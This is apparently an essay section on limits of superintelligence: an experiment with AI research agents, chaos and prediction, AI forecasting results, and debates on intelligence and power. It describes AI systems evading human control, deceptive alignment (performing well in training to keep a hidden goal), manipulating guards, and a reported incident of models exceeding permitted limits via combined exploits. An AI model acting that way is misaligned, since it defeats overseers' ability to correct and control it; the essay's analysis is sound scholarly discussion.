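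The main disagreement is about what form superintelligence would take and who could control it. Evans and colleagues compare the growth of superintelligence to that of a city and want institutions in which AI systems and people check one another. This advice makes sense if power stays spread out, but it would be less useful if a hundred agents came to act as a single agent, as Yudkowsky fears.

### An experiment with AI researchers

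An intelligence explosion would require AI systems to take over AI research, including the parts that depend on researchers' shared sense of what makes good work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how far this has gone. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, trying to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It had $3,000 to spend on running the model, extra credits for experiments and full access to the web. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agent's papers.

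The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They complained of badly chosen data and of conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar results.

The two agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviews identified many of the faults that the human authors later found, so the agents had a fairly accurate account of what was wrong by the field's standards. They mostly responded by adding caveats instead of improving the research. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed direction, and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

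Answering criticism by adding caveats doesn't show that the agents are incapable of judgement, since weak graduate students do the same and are not thought incapable of it, though a follower of Wittgenstein might see in it the difference between making moves in a game and holding oneself to its rules. The experiment also doesn't test Fenoglio's claim, because even a perfect score would not have given the agents a position from which to make commitments.

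The two case studies show that agents capable of the engineering can still fail at the judgement. They cannot show how often this happens, in which fields, or how long it will last, and Kirgis and colleagues plan a larger study with newer models. The cause is also unclear. The agents worked for days without colleagues, and no person attempted the task under the same conditions, so the agents may have failed because they lacked a research community or simply because they lacked skill.

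The graders' bias could also have affected the result, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Anonymous review would avoid this bias but is unreliable in other ways. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. Such disagreement matters most for borderline papers, and Kirgis and colleagues considered both AI-written papers clear failures.

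The results do fit Chollet's argument about bottlenecks. Once agents can do the engineering, research moves only as fast as someone can choose worthwhile questions and recognise when an approach has failed. People currently make these judgments, and an intelligence explosion would depend on machines learning to make them too.

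## From superintelligence to omniscience: the limits of prediction

Some forecasts of superintelligence include a machine that foresees everything. It designs medicines that need no trials, knows how a war will end and anticipates whatever its makers might do to stop it. Grim's argument that no set contains all truths does little to refute such a forecast, because a machine could be ignorant of most truths and still foresee everything that mattered to it. A more useful question is how much more a mind can know by being more intelligent, which depends on why the knowledge is missing. Small errors may grow until they ruin a prediction, the evidence may not exist, the calculation may take too long, or the predictor may be part of what it is trying to predict.

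### Errors that grow

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so that two nearly identical starts soon lead to very different results. Heninger (2023) illustrates this with a simplified game of pinball. Three discs stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board. Each has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is at least 5 cm. The player launches the ball and tries to keep it bouncing between the discs for as long as possible.

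Suppose that the player launches two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart.

1. The balls hit a disc at slightly different points, where its curved surface faces in slightly different directions. The difference in angle is at least *d*/R.
2. The bounce doubles this difference, just as turning a mirror by one degree turns the reflected beam by two. The paths now separate at an angle of at least 2*d*/R.
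3. By the time the balls reach the next disc, at least L away, they are at least 2L*d*/R apart.

With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. If the player knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m, twelve bounces increase the error by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball that should have hit a disc in the middle may miss it completely.

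The same calculation shows how far ahead anyone can predict. If a prediction becomes useless once the error reaches some size D, the number of bounces until then is

N = log(D/*d*) / log 5

To predict one more bounce, the player has to measure five times more precisely, so the number of bounces the player can predict grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces until the error exceeds a disc's radius |
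|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) | 7 |
| 1 nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) | 11 |
| 0.1 nanometres (the width of an atom) | 12 |

Heninger argues that twelve bounces is a limit in principle because, under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, determining the ball's position more exactly would make its velocity less certain. That limit seems too low for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, a rough calculation from the uncertainty principle alone gives a limit of about 22 bounces.

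In practice, other disturbances would spoil the prediction sooner. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what a superintelligence could not know, cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculation that the gravity of people standing near a billiard table makes the paths of ideal balls uncertain after six or seven collisions. The number of predictable bounces grows only with the logarithm of the initial precision, so even if Heninger is wrong about the smallest possible error by a factor of ten million, the player gains only ten bounces.

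*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos limits what any mind bound by the laws of physics can predict, even one with unlimited memory and computing power. In a chaotic system, approximate knowledge of the present doesn't give even approximate knowledge of the distant future. After about ten days, for example, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. This is the paper's answer to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and for which nothing in the future would be uncertain.

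Heninger and Johnson accept that some features of chaotic systems can be predicted. The statistics of a chaotic system are often stable, so people can be confident that next July in Paris will be warmer than next January without knowing the temperature on any particular day. But in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson add that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and they think it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are unpredictable in principle. They admit that nobody yet knows whether chaos in neurons affects what a whole person does.

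### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger concludes that someone who can't predict the ball's motion can't plan to play consistently well. LessWrong readers objected strongly to this conclusion, and his own account of the game supports them. Expert pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They avoid the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic, so their scores don't depend on predicting twelve bounces.

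A player could also control the chaos. A machine with a fast camera that could nudge the ball after every bounce would need to predict only one bounce ahead, over which an error of one millimetre grows to five. It could then correct the path and repeat the process, so it might keep the ball between the discs all day with measurements no finer than a millimetre. Engineers already do something like this in experimental fusion reactors, where fast control systems keep adjusting the magnets around hot gas that would otherwise escape in a fraction of a second. Sensitivity even helps the controller, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect.

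Control, however, requires a machine to keep observing the system and to be able to act on it. If the machine can no longer observe the ball, the errors start to grow again. A machine that could influence a storm only once, a month in advance, could predict little about the effect of its push. Chaos therefore limits plans that must run for a long time without correction, such as a scheme that depends on exactly how a hundred people react to a single message.

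Other readers thought the article conflated omniscience with being far more capable than humans, which may be possible even though omniscience is not. A machine that did the work of a trillion clever people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal, would be no better than anyone else at predicting the thirteenth bounce, but it would be far better at most other things. Heninger and Johnson agree that many tasks leave ample room for improvement, so they and their critics mainly disagree about how many important tasks are limited by chaos in the way that predicting the thirteenth bounce is. The critics have the better case for tasks where an agent can choose its methods, and Heninger and Johnson for questions about what a chaotic system will do if left alone.

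### Evidence that nobody recorded

Suppose someone tossed a coin in 1850, told nobody the result and died. If no trace of the toss survives, heads and tails fit the remaining evidence equally well. A more intelligent investigator could look in places nobody had thought of, such as the person's letters, but couldn't work out the result without any evidence of it. *The Structure of Opacity* calls such questions data-limited, because many different histories would have left the same evidence.

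Yudkowsky thinks people greatly underestimate how much a mind could infer from the evidence it has. His 2008 short story "That Alien Message" is set in a world where the average person would have an IQ of 140 by our standards. Stars across the galaxy begin to flicker in a pattern timed so that one bit reaches Earth each second. After about a month and a half, the bits form a single picture of just over four million bits. The next picture comes ten years later. Physicists and cryptographers spend the decades between pictures working out what kind of universe could have produced them. The senders turn out to be simulating humanity on a computer, and they think far more slowly than the people inside. After thousands of years of pictures, the people have inferred much of the senders' physics, and they begin to guess at the senders' psychology and plan their escape.

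The humans represent a superintelligence, and the aliens represent us. Yudkowsky accepts that the amount of data limits what anyone can learn from it. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But thirty bits are enough to pick out one possibility from a billion equally likely ones, and an ordinary photograph contains millions of bits. He therefore claims that a superintelligence attached to a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple.

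The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, wrote a reply to that claim. He agrees that a superintelligence could learn a great deal from the first few frames, including that objects exist, are three-dimensional and can accelerate. But the returns diminish quickly, and the two-thousandth frame of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first twenty. A better camera also doesn't help if the lens cap is on. The value of data depends on their relevance to the question, which a count of bits doesn't measure.

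Newton's theory holds that all masses attract one another, but in a film of two falling apples, both move down and neither moves towards the other. The attraction between two ordinary apples half a metre apart is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To explain the fall by gravity, the machine would have to suppose that something vastly heavier than anything in view lay just out of sight. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Physicists needed a delicate balance in a sealed enclosure to isolate the force between two objects, and the evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from telescopes. At the end, titotal reveals that his own pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics. No physicist could correctly deduce relativity from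 them, because the programs that produced them didn't include it.

Yudkowsky's claim is easier to defend if he meant only that the machine would think of general relativity, not that it would have reason to believe it. The accelerating spaceship resembles one of Einstein's starting ideas. But thinking of a theory is much less useful than knowing that it is true. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a forum post that summarises the story, gives a more modest version, in which one or two frames are enough for something like Galileo's law that falling objects accelerate steadily. Even this is optimistic, because two positions give only an average speed and any three fit some constant acceleration. The fourth frame is the first that could test the law.

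A real superintelligence would have libraries, laboratories and the internet, as titotal acknowledges. His argument therefore mostly suggests that it would run experiments and be limited by how long they take. The argument is a good response to the idea that a newly built machine could deduce the effects of a new drug before any patient has taken it.

### Calculations that take too long

A mind could have all the evidence and the right laws and still not know what follows from them. For example, no computer program can always determine whether another will eventually stop or run for ever, which is one reason why no computer could run AIXI. If a program called Oracle could do this, someone could write another program, Contrary, that runs Oracle on Contrary's own code and then does the opposite of what Oracle predicts. Contrary would run for ever if Oracle predicted that it would stop, and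 stop if Oracle predicted that it would run for ever, so Oracle would be wrong in either case. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

These results apply to a superintelligence that runs on a computer. They show that no single method works for all programs, but they don't show that any particular program is beyond analysis. A program that only prints "hello", for example, will clearly stop. A machine could also analyse most of the programs people actually write and give no answer for the rest.

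Other problems have a method that always works but takes far too long. A driver who has to visit 20 places and return to the start has about 60 million billion possible routes. With 60 places, there are roughly as many routes as atoms in the observable universe. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method finds the shortest route on every possible map, although nobody has proved it.

However, drivers rarely need the shortest route. A method from the 1970s quickly finds a route that is never more than 50% longer than the shortest, and usually much closer to it. Many maps are also far easier to solve than the worst case. In 2006, computer scientists found a route through 85,900 points and proved that no other was shorter.

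*The Structure of Opacity* uses chess as an example of a calculation without a known shortcut. A table could list the best move in every position, but it would be far too large to build. Researchers trained a neural network on a leading chess program's evaluations to see whether it could choose good moves without searching ahead. It reached grandmaster level in fast games but remained weaker than the program it had learned from. The essay takes this as evidence that searching is hard to avoid. But the network could also beat nearly every human without perfect answers, so having them may make little practical difference.

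Approximation doesn't help when only an exact answer is useful. For example, a decryption key that is 99% correct won't decrypt a message. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product alone. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found two ways to make older keys, whose products have about 309 digits, easier to attack. Keys twice as long remain secure.

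In December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption systems now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. These discoveries don't make hard problems easy in general, but nobody has proved that breaking RSA must be hard. A forecaster who counts on a problem being too difficult for a superintelligence needs to know whether mathematicians have proved that it is difficult or have only failed to find a shortcut.

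### Predictors inside the world they predict

Oracle fails to predict Contrary because Oracle's answer affects what Contrary does. Wolpert showed in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008) that every predictor inside the universe faces a version of this problem, regardless of the laws of physics or how fast it computes.

Wolpert considers a device that people can set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the universe. Since the device is part of the universe, one of these questions is whether its own answer will be no. If the device answers yes, its answer isn't no, so it is wrong. If it answers no, its answer is no, so it is wrong again, and therefore no such device can be right about everything.

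He also proved that two devices cannot each predict everything about the other, provided that the setup of one doesn't restrict the setup of the other. Suppose someone asks machine A whether machine B will answer yes, and asks B whether A will answer no. If both are right and A answers yes, then B answers yes, so A answers no. If both are right and A answers no, then B answers no, so A answers yes. Both cases are contradictory, so at least one machine is wrong.

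Laplace's all-knowing intelligence is therefore impossible inside the universe, even without chaos. But Wolpert's theorem allows one device to predict another completely, as long as the second can't do the same in return. A superintelligence might therefore be able to predict people who couldn't predict it. The theorem matters more for a contest between two superintelligences, since at least one of them must be unable to predict the other completely. It also concerns only perfect accuracy, and a machine could fail on a few peculiar questions about its own answers while being right about nearly everything else.

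Forecasts of human affairs cause a milder form of the same trouble, because people react to them. *The Structure of Opacity* mentions market forecasts that move the market. An accurate forecast can still be possible. For example, suppose people avoid a beach when they expect a crowd. If the council forecasts 10,000 visitors, 4,000 come, and if it forecasts 2,000, 8,000 come. If attendance changes steadily between these figures, a forecast of 6,000 will bring exactly 6,000 people. A forecaster who understands how people react can announce that number, but no announced forecast can be correct about someone who, like Contrary, is determined to prove it wrong.

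### How well AI systems forecast events

Forecasting tournaments provide some evidence of how much better than the best human forecasters it is possible to be. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) runs a series called FutureEval, in which AI systems estimate the probability of future events, so they can't be trained on the answers. The questions cover elections, company results, epidemics and much else. In February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI would overtake its team of professional forecasters by mid-2027.

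*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of leading bots against the Pros over six tournaments. Zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bots' average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
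| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros have beaten the bots every time, but in both 2026 tournaments the gap was small enough to be due to chance. In the spring, Metaculus reported a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the gap on the 99 questions the two teams shared. Individual Pros still did well. Nine of the ten took the top nine places in the spring, though only four beat every bot in the summer.

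In a separate competition, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions cover only about the next four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

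The bots' main advantage seems to be the amount they can read. For one question, Preseen's system interpreted election results that Ethiopia's election board had published in Amharic. A bot can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week. This is a gain in knowledge, but it comes from finding evidence that somebody had already recorded.

The results of ForecastBench, a test that compares AI models with superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments), are also disputed. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that the best models had probably caught up. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the models are being compared with superforecasters' past performance. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because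 it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. Wilson's results are better evidence because the Pros and the bots answered the same questions in the same months. Those results suggest that the best bots are now about level with expert forecasters.

AI systems that match expert forecasters could be close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, or far below it. Dominus (2026) examined the ForecastBench questions for which forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Of 527 forecasters, human and artificial, none clearly beat the price. The price may already have reflected nearly all the available information, or no forecaster may yet have been good enough to find the rest. An older result suggests that skill can greatly increase how far ahead people can forecast reliably. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study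 by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were as reliable as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

A machine that planned its own actions would also need to know what would happen if it did one thing rather than another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions of this kind than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts expected the systems to improve gradually but thought they were still behind the best superforecasters.

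### Weather and its horizon

Weather is a better test of the limits of prediction because scientists have an estimate of the limit. Hindustan Times puts it at about 15 days, while Heninger and Johnson think simulations become useless after ten. They note that short-range forecasts have improved roughly linearly, and guess that computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder. The pinball formula suggests the same pattern.

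AI has improved forecasts within this horizon. In *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2024), Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their model GenCast beat the leading conventional system on about 97% of 1,320 measures, for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. GenCast predicts many possible futures with their probabilities, which is a sensible way to forecast a chaotic system.

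The horizon of weather prediction may be less certain than it seems. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Vonich and Hakim took GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, and adjusted the starting conditions of its forecasts for 2020 to better match the weather that followed. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. Better measurements of the atmosphere might therefore extend the horizon considerably, unless GraphCast fails to amplify small errors as the real atmosphere does. Nobody could have issued these forecasts in 2020, because the adjustments required knowing the later weather.

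## From superintelligence to omnipotence: the limits of power

Some forecasts describe a machine that nobody can stop. It takes over the world's computers, invents new weapons and talks its guards into letting it out. Forecasters usually infer this power from the machine's intelligence, but whether this follows depends on what they mean by "intelligence".

### Skill and success

*Intelligence Explosion* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". An agent optimises when it steers the world towards outcomes it prefers. "Cross-domain" excludes programs that can do this only at chess, and "efficient" means that an agent gets no credit for having more resources. If two agents start with the same resources, the more intelligent one is therefore the one that gets more of what it wants, which makes "more intelligence means more power"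 true by definition. But nobody can tell from the definition which machines are intelligent. A program that solves hard mathematical problems might be poor at getting what it wants.

If "intelligence" instead means cognitive skill, such as reasoning, remembering and learning, someone could be very intelligent but have little power. Under that definition, the claim that more intelligence brings more power needs evidence.

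Readers of LessWrong have given examples of the gap between skill and success. In a discussion titled *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*, one reader points out that a billion dollars would greatly increase his ability to achieve his goals without making him more intelligent. Another replies that Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence rightly ignores money, because an agent's reasoning abilities are all it carries into every environment. A comment on *Disentangling competence and intelligence* describes the opposite case, in which a highly intelligent person's weak will keeps her from acting on what she knows.

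The philosopher Magnus Vinding thinks that confusing these meanings distorts the debate about AI. His *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* (2017) discusses the claim that intelligence is the only advantage people have over lions. An intelligent person without arms or legs could do nothing to stop a lion. People also have hands, voices, an upright walk and a culture built up over thousands of years, and together these produced the tools that keep lions away.

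Vinding regards the brain as one tool among many, necessary for nearly everything people do but rarely sufficient. He compares IQ to a country's GDP, which is informative and predicts a lot but depends on countless different things. Nobody expects GDP to explode at a certain level. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, he also questions Muehlhauser and Salamon's view that it would be a radical shift for machines to take over the design of machines. He thinks progress comes from many tools that improve one another. For example, better materials help people harvest more energy, which leads to better knowledge and still better materials.

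Vinding is right that a brain achieves nothing by itself, but a new AI, unlike an unarmed person facing a lion, could use the factories, laboratories and internet that people have already built. Vinding replies that everyone else could use them too. The more advanced a society is, the more technology an AI would have to master before it could take over, and the more people would know about the risks. An AI's power would therefore depend on how far ahead it was of people who had the same tools.

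### Three conceptions in one argument

In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, James Fodor says he thinks Bostrom's 2014 book relies at different times on three conceptions of intelligence: the whole range of human cognitive abilities, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. Fodor judges how plausible four steps of Bostrom's argument are under each.

| Step in the argument | Whole range of abilities | Single quantity | Prediction and planning |
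|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself very quickly | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| It gains every important power | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| It has absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| It never changes its goals | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column shows all four steps as likely, so Fodor concludes that the argument works only if the meaning of "intelligence" changes from one step to another. For example, he grants that a machine with every human ability would be better than people at designing AI. But exponential growth requires a single quantity that feeds back into itself, and a mixture of many abilities may not contain one.

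Fodor admits that these judgements are vague and subjective, and some of them seem too confident. A commenter on the essay replies that a machine could improve several abilities at once, as Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion also allows. The commenter also points out that people with a deep grasp of literature and a talent for moral philosophy have sometimes wanted terrible things. A defender of Bostrom could therefore use "intelligence" to mean the whole range of abilities throughout the argument. This would remove the equivocation, but each of the four steps would then need separate evidence.

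### Intelligence that questions its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a similar charge against a shorter argument.

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.)
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which includes the risk of human extinction.

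Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. The first premise needs general intelligence, the broad kind that people have. The second needs instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal.

Müller and Cannon use a chess program to show why instrumental intelligence alone isn't dangerous. However well the program plays, it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to realise that it could also win by seizing the electricity supply or killing its opponents. That requires considering a wider "frame" than the game, as an adult does when letting a child win so that both enjoy playing. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could do this would not also consider whether winning justified such actions. They imagine a much improved Go program and object that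 theorists allow it the thought "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go".

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He uses the standard example of a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns the whole world into paperclips, including people. Such a machine could consider whether preserving ecosystems was a better goal, but it could only compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. Since switching goals would usually mean fewer paperclips, it would keep its original goal.

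Häggström allows for exceptions. Suppose a stronger AI threatens to destroy the machine and its paperclips unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The machine would change its goal, but it would do so for the sake of the paperclips.

He also explains why the Go program might never conclude that killing everyone is bad, even though it could understand the idea perfectly well. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false statements, such as "The moon is made of green cheese". If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", the statement "killing everyone is bad" is false when killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged.

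Objective moral truths might undermine the reply, but Häggström thinks they would do so only if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them and knowing them would make the agent act on them. He doubts that such truths exist and meet both conditions, but admits that his argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of making paperclips. Even if they did, people might not be safe, since it could be morally right to replace humans with beings that enjoy life more.

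Häggström uses one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. An anthropologist can explain exactly what a taboo forbids without feeling bound by it, and a machine might understand human morality in the same way. But his defence is mostly about goals and doesn't establish that the machine would escape human control. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, a sufficiently intelligent machine could by definition escape control, but someone still has to show that better reasoning would give a machine that ability.

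### Bostrom's superpowers

Bostrom tries to fill this gap with six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification (improving AI systems, including itself), strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A machine that had them could make up for its lack of a body by earning or stealing money online and paying people to do physical work, or by persuading them to do it for nothing. A machine that was very good at intelligence amplification could give itself any of the other superpowers it lacked.

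Bostrom thinks the result could be a decisive strategic advantage, which means that nobody could stop the machine from pursuing its goals. This is much less than omnipotence, because a machine could have such an advantage over its rivals without being able to do anything that physics forbids, so the paradox of the stone doesn't arise. But each superpower is a skill, and how much power a skill brings depends on the circumstances. A superb hacker can gain a lot from badly protected computers but nothing from a computer with no network connection, unless someone can be persuaded to connect it.

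### Capability without control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to avoid the word "intelligence". In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that power is what matters, and define it as the ability to modify one's environment. Knowledge and technology have given people today the power to alter the planet's climate, which their distant ancestors lacked despite having very similar biology.

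Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Those who fear superintelligence expect greater capability to bring greater power, and they mostly try to ensure that powerful systems will have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to stop capable systems from acquiring so much power. A company could give a system access only to the files it needs, monitor its work, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it passes a set limit.

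Capability and power are different. A brilliant prisoner may have less power than a dull guard. But someone has to maintain the restrictions on an AI system, and companies have reasons to loosen them, because a system that can send emails and spend money is more useful than one that can't. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to discourage recklessness, since poorly controlled AI makes too many costly errors. This works best when the errors appear early and the company itself bears the losses. Greater capability can also help a system get around its restrictions. In the incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, models exceeded their permitted limits by combining exploits that nobody had foreseen.

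Narayanan and Kapoor also say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI". They recognise that chess is an exception, because a grandmaster working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves, but they think few real tasks depend so heavily on rapid calculation. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools and stay in charge of the whole system. Comparing AI with people who use it is fair as long as the people contribute something. If a task becomes like chess, adding a person only slows the AI down, and people who insist on making the decisions themselves will lose to those who let the AI decide.

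They make two predictions that could show whether such tasks are rare. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit that chance imposes in both areas. The forecasting prediction has held so far, since the best bots are about level with expert forecasters.

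### Long plans in a noisy world

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of scientific research. They doubt that it would have a comparable advantage in long-term strategy, because the world is partly chaotic and many events become unpredictable after some time. Beyond that point, a brilliant planner can do no better than someone following a few simple rules.

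Barak and Edelman compare two ways of using AI in a company. An AI adviser suggests particular decisions, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and explains them in terms its human boss can check. An AI chief executive follows a strategy so intricate that nobody can explain why it should work, much as a chess program may sacrifice its queen for a better position many moves later. The company would have to trust the AI for years before seeing any benefit. They think the adviser is plausible, but find almost no evidence that such intricate strategies would work outside games. They conclude that people with AI tools for short tasks could compete with an AI that has long-term plans.

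As evidence, they cite a study by Dal Bó and colleagues of how Swedish men in various occupations had scored on army entrance tests.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score, in standard deviations above the mean | Average annual earnings, in kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executive, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executive, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
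| Member of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Economist | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctor | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Doctors scored higher than the heads of large companies, who earned three times as much. Societies evidently don't choose leaders mainly for their test scores. But chief executives of larger companies had higher scores, so cognitive skill may help people lead. None of these men was as far above the others as a superintelligence would be, so we can infer little from the figures about what an enormous cognitive advantage would be worth.

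Barak and Edelman consider one at a time the superpowers that Bostrom says a superintelligence could have. They classify hacking, technology research and economic productivity as the work of engineers, scientists and middle managers, who don't usually run countries. If most progress in AI comes from using more computers, an AI would need to acquire hardware to improve itself, which is slower than rewriting code. They also doubt that superior intelligence helps much with social manipulation, and give the example of a person trying to take a bone from a dog.

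The dog is a poor example for their case, because its owner can usually get the bone by offering it steak. Their point about occupations is also less reassuring than it sounds. Engineers rarely seize power, but they have families and salaries and must obey the law. A thousand expert hackers with the same goal could do great harm without a clever long-term strategy.

In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI will change the world but won’t take it over*, one reader objects that Barak and Edelman consider only one way people could lose control and neglect two others. One of these is deceptive alignment. A system that happened to acquire a long-term goal during training would have a reason to perform well on every short task, because poor performance would lead the training process to change its goal. Its developers might then believe they had built a tool with only short-term aims. So companies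 can't avoid long-term planners simply by training AI on short tasks, even if Barak and Edelman are right about how effective long-term planning is.

### What thinking cannot speed up

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggests that the economic idea of marginal returns applies to intelligence. If a farmer keeps hiring workers for the same field, each new worker eventually adds less to the harvest than the last, because there isn't enough land. Amodei lists things that could similarly run short and limit what extra intelligence adds.

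- Cells, animals and people react at their own speed, so experiments on them take time.
- Some questions need data that nobody has, such as measurements from a larger particle accelerator.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and the need for people's consent slow many changes down.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

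Such limits can have a large effect. Suppose researchers take ten years to develop a new drug, spending four years thinking and six running trials. They run three two-year trials, one after another, and the first two fail.

| | Years of thinking | Years of trials | Total | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 4 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Thinking ten times faster | 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Thinking infinitely fast | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.7 |
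| Thinking infinitely fast and choosing the right drug first | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Thinking infinitely fast is hardly more useful than thinking ten times faster, because the trials still take six years. Better thinking helps much more if it changes which trials are necessary. Here, a researcher who could tell in advance which drug would work would need only one trial. But a company with enough money and volunteers could also cut the trials to two years, without better thinking, by running all three at once. If it thought at ordinary speed for four years, it would finish in six, the same as a company that thought infinitely fast but ran its trials one after another.

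Amodei is more optimistic than his list suggests. He expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, about ten times the normal speed. In the example, this would mean finishing in one year, so the trials would have to take at most a sixth as long. His forecast therefore depends on AI finding ways to avoid many experiments or run them much faster. He thinks AI will eventually get around many of the obstacles, but never around physical laws.

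Some critics think he still underestimates what intelligence can do. They argue that the known laws of physics are very compact, so a powerful enough machine could in principle calculate much of what people now discover by experiment. But the laws don't include the facts they apply to, so nobody could deduce from them that dogs exist. Even a superintelligence would probably find it impractical to calculate a whole animal's behaviour atom by atom. A better argument for the critics is that a superintelligence might need far fewer experiments than people do, because it would choose them better and learn more from each one. How many fewer is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between drugs and microchips.

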